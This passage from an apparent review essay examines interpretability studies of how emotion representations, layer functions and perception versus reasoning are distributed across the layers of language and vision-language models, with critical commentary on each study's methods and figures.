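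The drop to zero also doesn't show that the model represents denial itself, since the model could have just learned to weaken emotional content after "not".

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. For example, "her" in that sentence might refer to a friend whom the text has described as calm. At the original emotion words, the score for the matching emotion rose in the early layers and stayed high through all the later ones. At "her", the score for the friend's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low.

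At the word "her", the model retrieved the emotion of the person the word refers to, which requires identifying that person and what the text said about them. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that late layers just spread an average mood over the text, because averaging would bring both emotions to "her".

The literal content of the original emotion words remained readable at every depth, so later layers can add context-driven content without losing stimulus-driven content.

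### From the user's emotion to the coming reply

In many conversations, the user and the assistant have a similar tone, so a high "happy" score could reflect either the user's mood or the tone of the reply. To separate these, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that should get a reply in a different tone. One user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about, and another has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Each message ends with "What do you think?"

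The researchers compared the emotion scores at the full stop near the end of the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant" and found a correlation of only 0.11. In all eight cases, the "loving" score was much higher at the colon, whatever the user's mood.

They then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the scores over those tokens. The scores at the colon correlated with the scores in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the user's full stop. The colon is the same token in every conversation, so any variation there comes from the context, and much of it seems to concern the reply.

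The three correlations are hard to reconcile if they all describe the same scores. With a correlation of only 0.11 between the full stop and the colon, the two together would have to predict the reply almost perfectly. The researchers may have used a different set of emotions for the 0.11, so comparing 0.87 with 0.59 is safer than drawing conclusions from all three numbers.

The activations at the colon are the same for every reply that the model might write to a given prompt, so they can only reflect the typical tone. The user's situation also affects both these activations and the reply, so a high "terrified" score at the colon might represent the danger of the overdose, the concern in the planned answer, or both. An experimenter could separate these by keeping the message about the overdose and adding an instruction to answer in either a grave or a cheerful tone. The score would be output-directed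 if it changed with the instruction, and an assessment of the situation if it changed with the dose.

Sofroniew and colleagues offer some further evidence by comparing the model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. On the same prompts, the two versions' emotion scores at the colon differed more in later layers. They think this fits the idea that late layers reflect the planned reply, since this training mostly changes how the model responds. But small changes in every layer would also add up in the residual stream, so the difference would probably grow somewhat with depth even if no layer had a special connection to the reply.

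### Two speakers in one layer

The researchers also asked whether the model keeps track of the user's emotion while it writes its own reply. They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, then built separate vectors for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns.

The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were much the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion also resembled each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the first group. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern. The model therefore seems to represent an emotion as belonging to the current speaker or the other speaker, rather than to the user or Claude in particular.

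Parallel streams can run within a single layer. For example, one set of directions can represent that the user is frightened while another represents that the reply is calm. Knowing only the layer is not enough to tell whose emotion a direction represents.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

The scores on the paired prompts followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current or coming words. None of the pairs showed an emotion persisting in the model the way sadness usually persists in a person who reads something cheerful after receiving terrible news. The researchers therefore looked separately for a representation of a speaker's emotion that would be present at every token.

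Each generated dialogue began with a description of one character's emotion. The character then expressed it, hid it, or talked about something else. A single classifier learned to identify which of 15 emotions had been described, using activations from that character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
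| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The classifier did not work on ordinary documents, despite these promising numbers. Its scores there were very low, and the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

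The low accuracy for neutral topics supports the same conclusion. In that condition, the researchers took existing neutral conversations and generated only the opening description, so the words of the conversation could not reveal the emotion. In the other four conditions, a model was given the character's emotion and wrote the whole text, so the wording could contain traces of that emotion. The neutral condition comes closest to changing the context while keeping the words the same, and its accuracy was by far the lowest, at 38.6%. That is still well above chance, but the opening description names the emotion, and attention can look it up when needed.

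The researchers built vectors only from dialogues in which a character hid an emotion. The resulting vector for anger had little in common with the ordinary anger vector. It scored high when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be, and adding it to the activations made a character who was furious about his wife's infidelity say that he was "just so hurt". The researchers call this "emotion deflection" because the vector seems to represent not showing an emotion, rather than the hidden emotion itself.

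The search does not rule out a lasting state. Such a state might be nonlinear, or the model might keep the information in the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieve it only when it matters. A transformer needs less than a brain does to keep an emotion constantly active, because the earlier text remains available at every step. For the same reason, an emotion that is absent from the current activations may still affect the next sentence.

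### Emotion at other depths in other models

Sofroniew and colleagues do not give Claude's number of layers, so their "early" and "late" are hard to compare with other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 vectors on Gemma-2-27B, a 46-layer model without assistant training. Hollowell measured how closely the arrangement of the vectors at each layer matched that at layer 31, about two thirds of the way through, but did not repeat the paired prompts.

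The similarity was about 0.89 to 0.90 through layer 21, averaged 0.98 in layers 22 to 26, and reached 0.999 in layers 27 to 34. The emotion words also became easier to read from the vectors with the logit lens. The median rank of an emotion's own word among 256,000 tokens improved from about 23,700th at layer 22 to 5,400th at layer 23. Hollowell calls this a "sharp seam".

The seam is the best candidate for a border in these studies, since two measures change within a few layers near the middle of the network. These measures describe how the emotions are arranged relative to one another and how close the vectors are to the output vocabulary, but neither compares words with context. Averaged token vectors, taken before any layer had run, already gave a similarity of 0.88 to layer 31, so most of the arrangement was present from the start and was completed at the seam. Hollowell also notes that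 the boundaries between bands of layers are a convention for reporting, and that the published results for Claude appear to change more smoothly.

The network did have to build one difference between emotions: arousal, or how intense an emotion is. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 in the averaged token vectors to 0.67 at layer 31. The correlation for the main axis of the vectors, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, started higher and rose less, from 0.48 to 0.72. So two aspects of the same emotions can develop quite differently across the layers.

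Some earlier studies found that emotion is easiest to read in a model's early layers, while others found that it is easiest in the middle layers. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) suspected that the studies disagreed because of their prompts. They trained linear probes to identify one of six emotions from the last token of a prompt, and varied the instructions around the same texts.

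When the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B was given tweets without an instruction, accuracy was highest in the early layers, at 57%, and then declined slightly. When a short instruction asked the model to identify the emotion, accuracy kept rising and reached 81% in layers 25 to 27. Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute this to the late layers keeping the emotion when the model needs it for the next token and otherwise replacing some of it with more useful information.

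The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because details of the wording evidently matter too. A longer instruction with the same intent reached only 58% on the tweets, almost the same as no instruction. An instruction may also change which token comes last, so this comparison is less well controlled than the comparison of paired prompts for Claude.

The text also affected the depth at which the probe could detect the emotion. For scenarios that a language model had written to evoke a clear emotion, the probe was right 89% of the time by layer 3 without any instruction. For people's accounts of events, its accuracy was 65% at that layer and never exceeded 73%. The probe can detect an emotion early when the words make it obvious, but an emotion that depends on the situation takes more layers to detect or never becomes as clear.

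Maheswaran and Desarkar also tried activation patching. Replacing the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks had little effect, even across five consecutive layers, while replacing the residual stream often changed the answer. They infer that information about emotion is distributed over many layers, which gives little support to the idea that it enters at a single boundary.

### How well "sensory" and "action" fit

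Sofroniew and colleagues describe three stages. The earliest layers encode the emotional tone of individual words, regardless of context. The "sensory" representations that follow concern the current phrase, and the "action" representations concern the phrase that the model predicts will come next. The paired prompts support the general progression from a word's tone to its meaning in context and then to content that helps predict the output, but they provide less support for the labels "sensory" and "action".

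The word "sensory" suggests registering what is present, but the meaning of a phrase already depends on combining words. Much of this content would count as cognition under the current-token criterion, while even the "action" layers would count as perceptual under the whole-prompt criterion.

The label "action" fits quite well at the colon before a reply, but less well on the user's own words, where the model is only reading. For example, in the Tylenol message, the user's words after the dose are about the pain being gone, so a layer that represented only the upcoming phrase should have a cheerful score. Instead, the late layers had a raised "terrified" score, which Sofroniew and colleagues themselves interpret as an assessment of the situation.

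It is also uncertain whether the vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that a method based on human emotion categories cannot distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. The "terrified" vector, for example, might represent mortal danger. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that details of their stories may have influenced the vectors. The finding that late layers depend more on context would largely stand, since danger also has to be inferred from context. But those layers might not be evaluative, because a model could recognize a situation as dangerous without treating it as unfavourable. However, Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering with the vectors changes which activities the model prefers.

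The experiments do not establish a sharp border. Most of the reported contrasts are between early and late layers, with no estimate of how many layers the change takes. The marriage and Tylenol results each come from a single pair of prompts. Negation became readable early at one token and late at another, and literal content stayed readable throughout at the emotion words.

A stronger test would pair each context with each version of the later words, as in the cake experiment. For example, the user could be planning either a party or a funeral after either "hard" or "good". With many such sets of prompts, an experimenter could check whether the influence of the marriage overtakes that of the event at the same depth each time.

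## Removing and rearranging layers in language models

The paired prompts compare what early and late layers represent, but they do not show how much a model needs each layer. Researchers can test this by deleting a layer or reordering the layers. The damage to the output gives a rough idea of what the layer contributed.

Lad, Lee and colleagues published the best-known account of such experiments in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised 2025). They studied 16 models from five families, with 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion weights. In their main experiments, on eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, without retraining. They compared each altered model's predictions with the original's.

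The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original top predictions. The damage depended strongly on depth. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged every model, leaving it very uncertain about the next token. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle of the network, deleting a layer did little damage and swapping two neighbours did even less.

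### The four-stage hypothesis

Lad and colleagues propose that the layers work in four stages. In the first, detokenization, the model assembles words and names from tokens. Their evidence includes the fragility of the first layer and the fact that early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. They also found an attention head near the start of one Pythia model that links the pieces of a long word. The attention to nearby tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that its decline in later layers might only mean that the model is drawing on a wider range of text.

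The second stage, feature engineering, builds representations of meaning. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. At the peak, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so the model seems to represent a word's meaning before using it to choose a token.

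In the third stage, prediction ensembling, many units jointly turn these features into a prediction. From about the midpoint of the model, the logit lens's predictions became more certain and closer to the final output. There were also more "prediction neurons", units in the feed-forward blocks that raise the probability of particular tokens, and these were most common about 85% of the way through. Probes that combined several of these units predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than probes on single units. Some were more accurate than the model's own top prediction, though that comparison favours the probes, which only had to learn about one suffix.

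The last stage is residual sharpening, in which "suppression neurons" lower the probability of unsuitable tokens. Running five consecutive layers twice each made the output more certain if those layers came from the second half of the model. Repeating layers about 80% to 90% of the way through also improved scores on standard tests.

Deletion alone separates a fragile beginning, a tolerant middle and, in some models, a fragile end, which is fewer than the four stages. The line between feature engineering and prediction ensembling depends on logit-lens results and counts of units, both of which change gradually. Lad and colleagues accept that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls the stages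 a "hypothesis".

### Assembling a word from its pieces

GPT-2 receives "Libertarian" as two tokens, "Liber" and "tarian". To represent the whole word at "tarian", the model has to fetch information from the previous token. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found much of this process in the weights of GPT-2's first layer, without running the model on any text.

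The vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ is the sum of a token vector $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. Before converting scores into shares, an attention head scores how much position $i$ should draw on an earlier position $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, $b$ comes from its biases, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are scaling factors from normalization. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. The term with $e_i W e_j^\top$ measures how well two tokens match, and Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for any pair in the vocabulary. For "tarian", the best match in one head was "Liber". For "iens", it was "sap", as in "sapiens". The best matches for "Jackson" included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

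Two other terms depend on position, and together they favour nearby tokens regardless of their content. At "tarian", the head therefore attends to a nearby "Liber". It then adds a transformed version of the vector at "Liber" to the residual stream at "tarian", where later components can use both parts of the word. Earlier researchers had found units in another model that respond to the whole word "Libertarian".

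Only some heads do this. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token scores separated genuine pairs from other combinations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the 12 heads scored 0.88, while four scored below 0.5. The result also corrects a detail in the four-stage account, which treats the first layer as a function of the current token alone. In GPT-2, the first layer already attends to earlier tokens. However, the scores show which tokens a head would attend to, not whether the model then builds the word, and many newer models handle position differently.

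Whether this counts as perception is debatable. It resembles the way a practised reader sees a word without working through its letters. It also uses a narrow range of information, as Green's account requires of perceptual processes. The first layer matches "Liber" with "tarian" from the tokens and their positions, whether the text is about politics or spelling. But any first layer is restricted in this way, because its input contains only tokens and positions.

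The current-token criterion assigns the meaning of "Libertarian" at the token "tarian" to cognition, because that meaning is context-driven. If the tokenizer had kept "Libertarian" as one token, the same meaning would have been stimulus-driven. A division between perception and cognition shouldn't depend on how a program splits words, so this looks like a fault in the criterion rather than a good reason to call detokenization cognitive. It is harder to say where assembly ends. "Perception-like" seems a fair description of joining "Liber" to "tarian", which takes knowledge of spelling. It is much less clear that the term fits joining "Michael" to "Jackson", which may already draw on knowledge of a person.

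### Three stages from translated questions

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divide a model's layers into conceptualization, reasoning and textualization stages. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen2-7B-Instruct (28 layers) logic and maths questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. At each layer, they compared the activations at the last token of the prompt.

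If the middle layers represent the problem and not its wording, their representations of the same question in two languages should be similar, while their representations of different questions in one language should differ. As predicted, similarity between translations rose early, stayed high through the middle and fell near the end, while similarity between different questions in one language fell and then rose again. This is good evidence that the middle layers depend less on the input language, but it does not show that they reason, because a layer that represented only the topic of each question could give the same pattern.

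Shao and colleagues set the first boundary where the curve for translated questions stops bending upward. If $g_k$ is the average similarity at layer $k$, they compute

$$\Delta^2 g_k = g_{k+1} - 2g_k + g_{k-1}$$

and take the first layer where the sign changes. For Llama on one logic dataset, the similarities at layers 0 to 3 were 0.582, 0.640, 0.745 and 0.772. That gives +0.047 at layer 1 and −0.078 at layer 2, so reasoning starts at layer 2. The similarity kept rising, though, to 0.851 at layer 12, and the sign changed again at every layer from 4 to 10. The rule finds where the fastest rise ends, and it would pick a different layer if a small fluctuation came earlier.

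They set the other boundaries by measuring how similar each layer's activations are to the next layer's. They call layers where this similarity exceeds 0.94 "idle reasoning" layers, and textualization begins after them. In the same Llama example, the idle layers run from 20 to 29. But similarity between the translations fell from 0.813 at layer 23 to 0.629 at layer 29, so by that measure the model's representations were already separating by language again during the idle stage.

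The outer boundaries were the same across tasks. Conceptualization took the first two layers in Llama and the first three in Qwen, and textualization took the last two in both. The boundary inside the reasoning stage varied. On a task that involves working out the order of objects, Llama used two more active layers than on the other logic tasks, while Qwen used two fewer. This gives little support to the idea that harder tasks use more layers.

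To choose which stage to train for a task, the researchers reduced the numerical precision of each stage's weights in turn, then kept one stage precise while reducing the rest. The active reasoning layers usually mattered most. They also made up most of the network, so they might have mattered most even if the real stage boundaries were elsewhere. The next table compares tuning the chosen stage with tuning every layer. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogicalDeduction are logic datasets, GSM8K contains maths word problems, and layer numbers start at 0.

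| Model and task | Layers in chosen stage | Accuracy before tuning | All layers tuned | Chosen stage tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ProofWriter | 2–19 | 45.7% | 56.1% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3, FOLIO | 2–19 | 55.4% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3, LogicalDeduction | 2–21 | 46.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3, GSM8K | 0–1 | 50.0% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2, ProofWriter | 3–25 | 48.0% | 53.2% | 53.5% |
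| Qwen2, FOLIO | 3–25 | 34.3% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2, LogicalDeduction | 3–23 | 50.3% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 3–25 | 78.9% | 74.5% | 75.8% |

Tuning one stage did better than tuning every layer in seven of the eight cases. Across all eight, it scored an average of 2.3 points higher and cut training time by 11.4%. For Qwen on maths, both kinds of tuning made the model worse. The Qwen results provide little evidence about location because the chosen stage covered at least 21 of 28 layers.

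Tuning just two layers of Llama raised its maths score by 24 points. But when Shao and colleagues used a different tuning method that spread the same number of trainable weights over all the layers, the score reached 72.4%. Most of the advantage over full tuning may therefore come from training fewer weights. On ProofWriter, the method that spread the weights over all the layers reached only 47.8%, so the choice of layers may have mattered more there.

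### A change at the midpoint

Csordás and colleagues found their main transition elsewhere, near the middle of the network. They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, and measured how much each layer added to the residual stream relative to what was already there. This relative contribution dropped sharply around the midpoint. Some decline is likely in any deep transformer because the stream grows as layers add to it, but that growth wouldn't explain a sudden drop.

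They also skipped one layer at a time while the model processed maths word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, although it affected the current prediction about as much. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens, layers in the second half had almost no influence on later tokens, apart from a few at the very top. Logit lens predictions also started to approach the final prediction about halfway through the network.

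This suggests two main phases, one that gathers and combines information and another that refines the next-token prediction. It also affects how to interpret the emotion scores in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Claude works like Llama, a "terrified" score in a late layer during the user's message may have little influence on the reply, while the same score at the colon before the reply could affect it considerably. To test this, an experimenter would have to intervene at both positions.

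The second half of the layers did not do extra reasoning on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens, using 20 examples at each level of difficulty. In the pretrained models, this average depth stayed about the same for harder maths problems and for questions that required more steps. Smaller models that they trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

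They also tried to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a separate 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same fractional depth matched best. The larger model seems to go through a similar sequence of stages in smaller steps, without adding a new stage at the end. This supports describing a layer's depth as a fraction of the model's total depth, at least within one family of models.

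### Running the layers in another order

The middle layers of some language models don't seem to form a strict sequence from perceiving to reasoning, since reversing them doesn't ruin the result. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) reversed middle layers in Llama 2 models and in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Performance fell gradually as they reversed more layers. A random order did less damage than a reversed one, and both did less than removing the layers. Running the middle layers side by side and averaging their outputs also worked fairly well on most tests.

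Maths word problems were the main exception, and scores generally fell faster on reasoning tests than on tests of common sense. Some computations therefore depend on the order of the middle layers. Sun and colleagues also replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre one, which did more harm than any other change they tried, including deleting the layers. The middle layers seem to use a common format, so that one can work on another's output, but each changes it differently.

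Running a block of layers twice can improve a model. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, the software developer dnhkng repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B and improved its scores on every test on a public leaderboard, while repeating a single layer did nothing. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from a similar method. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares six blocks of four layers and finds that the best blocks to repeat are usually in the middle.

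Repeating layers outside the middle of a model can also improve performance. Lad and colleagues found gains near the end, and *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports that duplicating the attention parts of the first layers often helped. These results weaken the inference that the middle is where a model thinks and that repetition lets it think longer.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, searched for sequences of skipped and repeated layers that would correct a model's wrong answers. They found many, but undoing a single change usually brought back the error. On one multiple-choice test, the sequences were fitted to the position of the correct answer, not its content. Some of these corrections are therefore probably weak evidence of how the model normally works.

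A language model's layers don't have to run in a fixed order. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that chooses the order of its layers for each input, and it performed about as well as the conventional models they compared it with. The order varied with the language and script of the text, and on sudoku and maze problems different orders carried out different strategies. In such a model, a layer's number doesn't indicate when it runs. Conventional models, whose layers run in a fixed order, may still have stages.

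### Separate stages, redundancy or small steps

Language models often tolerate changes to their middle layers better than changes to their first and last layers, which fits a division into three parts better than a division into two. If a single border separated perception from cognition, the damage from removing a layer would probably depend on which side of the border it was on. But the first and last layers are often both hard to remove, although they do different work. The middle layers might also be easier to remove for another reason, either because several do nearly the same thing or because each makes such a small change that the model works without it.

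Simple redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, because copies of one middle layer could not replace the others in Sun's experiments. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows that which layers seem removable also depends on the test. Garcia compared replacing one layer with a copy of another and swapping the positions of the two. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests picked out different layers, and removing those chosen by the swap test did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of test made no difference. Choosing a layer by the similarity of its activations also worked poorly in Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer chosen this way increased a standard measure of prediction error by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by the swap test. This is evidence against calling a layer "idle" just because its activations resemble its neighbours'.

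Small steps explain more of the evidence. They would explain why models tolerate the loss of a single layer, why performance declines gradually as researchers rearrange more layers, and why large and small models match at the same fractional depth. Csordás and colleagues also mention that other researchers removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a broad knowledge test but a larger effect on maths. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, that work included brief retraining, which may have let the remaining layers take over some of the missing steps.

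But small steps alone would not produce the sharp changes that Westerhoff and colleagues found in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They tried skipping and repeating every block of consecutive layers. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6. Repeating a block removes no layers but feeds the output of its last layer back into its first, so the collapse suggests that the early layers cannot work with the format used after layer 6. A second change came at layer 25, after which skipping layers did little harm. The similarity between layers' predictions changed at the same two depths.

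This is the best evidence for borders in these experiments, though it comes from one model and one multiple-choice test. The borders lie 17% and 69% of the way through the model. Shao and colleagues found borders at about 6% to 11% and 93% to 94%, and Csordás and colleagues put their main transition near 50%. These results need not contradict one another, because the studies used different models and measures, but a boundary from one study can't be relied on in another model.

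Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped single layers, except the first and last, at five points during the training of five models. The ranking of layers by how much damage skipping them caused was quite stable, with a median correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring points and 0.68 between the first and last. The amount of damage changed much more, mostly at a few layers. In small Pythia models, skipping a layer became more harmful during training mainly because each layer was adding more to the residual stream. Later layers became slightly less sensitive to a disturbance of a given size. A layer's importance in a deletion test therefore depends on both how much it adds to the stream and how strongly the rest of the network reacts.

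The average scores in these experiments have another weakness when used to find values or goals. A model that keeps 95% of its top predictions may still lose something important in the other 5%. In the Tylenol example, that could be the warning, so an experimenter would have to measure it separately.

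## Seeing and reasoning in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, so it allows a more direct test of perceptual layers than a text model does. Suppose a user sends a photograph of 16 tablets beside a bottle labelled "Tylenol 500mg" and asks whether it is safe to take them all. Counting the tablets and reading the label are perceptual tasks in the ordinary sense. Working out that the tablets contain 8,000 milligrams, and that this is too much, takes reasoning. If the layers divide into perception and cognition, damaging some layers should mainly impair the counting and reading, and damaging others should mainly impair the reasoning.

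### How a picture enters the language model

Vision-language models usually have three parts (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2025, *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*). An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, typically one for each small patch. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into image tokens that the language model can take as input. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the tokens of the question. While it writes an answer, it can attend to the image tokens at every layer.

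Researchers who look for perception and reasoning in these models mostly study the layers of the language model. These layers come after the image encoder, a deep network that has already done much of the visual processing. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with the vectors for words in the language model's vocabulary. Before the language model had processed them, only about 2% of the tokens that covered a labelled object were close to the vector for that object's name. The share rose to about 10% after the seventh layer.

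Fan and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5, a 32-layer vision-language model, so that the image tokens skipped the first few layers of the language model. The average score across several kinds of test was 52.7% in the original model, 52.9% when the image tokens entered at layer 6, and 51.3% when they entered at layer 10. The first few layers therefore add little that the model needs for seeing, at least after retraining. But the language model still does some visual processing. When the researchers switched off attention among the image tokens, the score for locating described objects fell from 54.0% to 37.2%, even with retraining.

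The encoder's layers also differ from one another. *Multimodal* models, which combine text with other inputs, often use an encoder called CLIP. According to *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), CLIP's deep layers are essential for reading text in pictures, while its shallow and middle layers work better for counting and judging position. A search for the border between perception-like and cognition-like layers that starts at the language model's first layer therefore starts partway through perception, and could miss a border inside the encoder.

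### Merging a mathematics model into LLaVA

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, make the clearest case for a division. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, whose language model began as Llama 3 and went through further training on pictures and text. Other developers had trained copies of Llama 3 on mathematics problems without pictures. Because the copies share a starting point, Chen and colleagues could combine their weights without any more training:

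$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{LLaVA}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (1-\lambda)(\theta_{\text{maths}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ denotes the weights of Llama 3, and the two differences are the changes from each kind of training. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the base weights cancel and the merged model is $0.9\,\theta_{\text{LLaVA}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{maths}}$. Merging does not change the image encoder or projector. The next table shows the results of merging with Dart-Prop, a mathematics model.

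| Test | LLaVA | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, mathematical questions | 25.4% | 28.9% |
| MathVista, general visual questions | 51.7% | 48.7% |
| MathVerse, most information in the text | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| MathVerse, whole question in the picture | 16.0% | 17.4% |
| MMStar, mathematical questions | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| DynaMath | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| MathVision | 13.8% | 14.8% |

The merged model did better on every mathematical test, and its gain on MathVerse was larger when the text carried most of the information. Both results would be expected if the merger improved reasoning and did not affect vision. But the model lost 3.0 points on general visual questions, nearly as much as the 3.5 points it gained on MathVista's mathematical ones. Chen and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ by its results on MathVista, so the other tests are better evidence of a gain.

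The method worked less well on other models. The best merger with Idefics2 gained about one point on average, and the much larger InternVL2 gained about one point on most tests. Qwen2-VL's score rose 0.6 points on MathVision but fell 0.6 points on MathVista's mathematical questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that models already trained on a lot of mathematical text have less to gain.

### Replacing one layer at a time

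To locate the abilities, Chen and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time, treating the attention and feed-forward parts separately. They used MathVista, taking its general questions as a test of perception and knowledge and its mathematical questions as a test of perception and reasoning.

Chen and colleagues first replaced LLaVA's weights with those of the original Llama 3, one layer at a time, which undid the visual training in each replaced layer. Accuracy on general questions fell more when they replaced early layers than late ones. Accuracy on mathematical questions rose, which suggests that learning to handle pictures had reduced LLaVA's mathematical ability. They then restored LLaVA's weights in the merged model, again one layer at a time, which undid the merger in each restored layer. Mathematical accuracy fell most when they changed later layers. They concluded that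 perception lies mainly in the early layers and mathematical reasoning in the middle and late ones.

The starting point of the mathematical layers is less clear. The paper's text says that "the later five or more layers" are crucial, while the figure caption describes a large drop from layer 5 onwards. In a 32-layer model, the first could mean only the last sixth of the network, but the second covers all but the first few layers. The caption is probably closer to the data, because it refers to a highlighted region of the plot and fits better with the paper's phrase "middle-to-late". If so, mathematical reasoning depends on most of the network, and no sharp border separates it from perception in the middle.

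In another experiment, Chen and colleagues disabled each part by setting all its weights to the same small number. In the original LLaVA, this did the most damage in the early-to-middle layers for both kinds of question. LLaVA started at 51.7% accuracy on general questions and 25.4% on mathematical ones, and its largest losses were about 25 and 10 percentage points. These losses were closer in proportion, at roughly half of its general accuracy and two fifths of its mathematical accuracy.

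Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to see a picture correctly before it can reason about it. In the Tylenol example, a model that miscounts the tablets will get the dose wrong even if it multiplies correctly. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that accuracy on mathematical questions does not measure reasoning separately from perception.

After the merger, disabling almost any layer reduced mathematical accuracy more than before. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning had spread to nearly all layers, while the distribution of perception had hardly changed. The spread is not surprising, since the merger altered every layer by the same proportion. But it weakens the idea that reasoning has a fixed place in the network, because a small change to the weights altered its distribution across layers.

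### Where training changed an ability

Replacing a layer's weights with those from before training shows where the training made a difference, which need not be where the ability resides. Suppose Llama 3 already did most of its multiplication in layer 10, and the mathematics training left that layer unchanged. Putting back the old weights would then have no effect, even though the model could not multiply without layer 10. The replacement in the merged model is also a small one. The merged weights differ from LLaVA's by only

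$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{LLaVA}} = 0.1\,(\theta_{\text{maths}} - \theta_{\text{LLaVA}})$$

so the experiment locates the benefit of a 10% adjustment and says little about the mathematical ability that LLaVA had to begin with.

The early effect of visual training has a similar alternative explanation. Llama 3 had learned from text alone, so its first layers had never received image tokens. Visual training may have changed those layers mostly so that they could pass image tokens on without distorting them. Fan and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA-1.5 supports this possibility, because image tokens could skip the first few layers once the model had adapted.

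Another problem is that the merger changed the length of some answers. Answers to geometry and algebra questions became more than two and a half times as long, while answers to general visual questions stayed about the same length. Across question types, accuracy rose almost in proportion to the increase in length. Restoring LLaVA's weights in a late layer might therefore lower mathematical accuracy by shortening the model's answers again, without reducing its ability to calculate.

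Longer answers also give a damaged layer more chances to cause a fatal mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it causes one at 0.2% of tokens. An answer of 50 tokens would avoid such a mistake about 90% of the time, but one of 125 tokens only about 78% of the time. This could explain why the merged model became more sensitive to damage in nearly every layer, even if each layer still did the same work.

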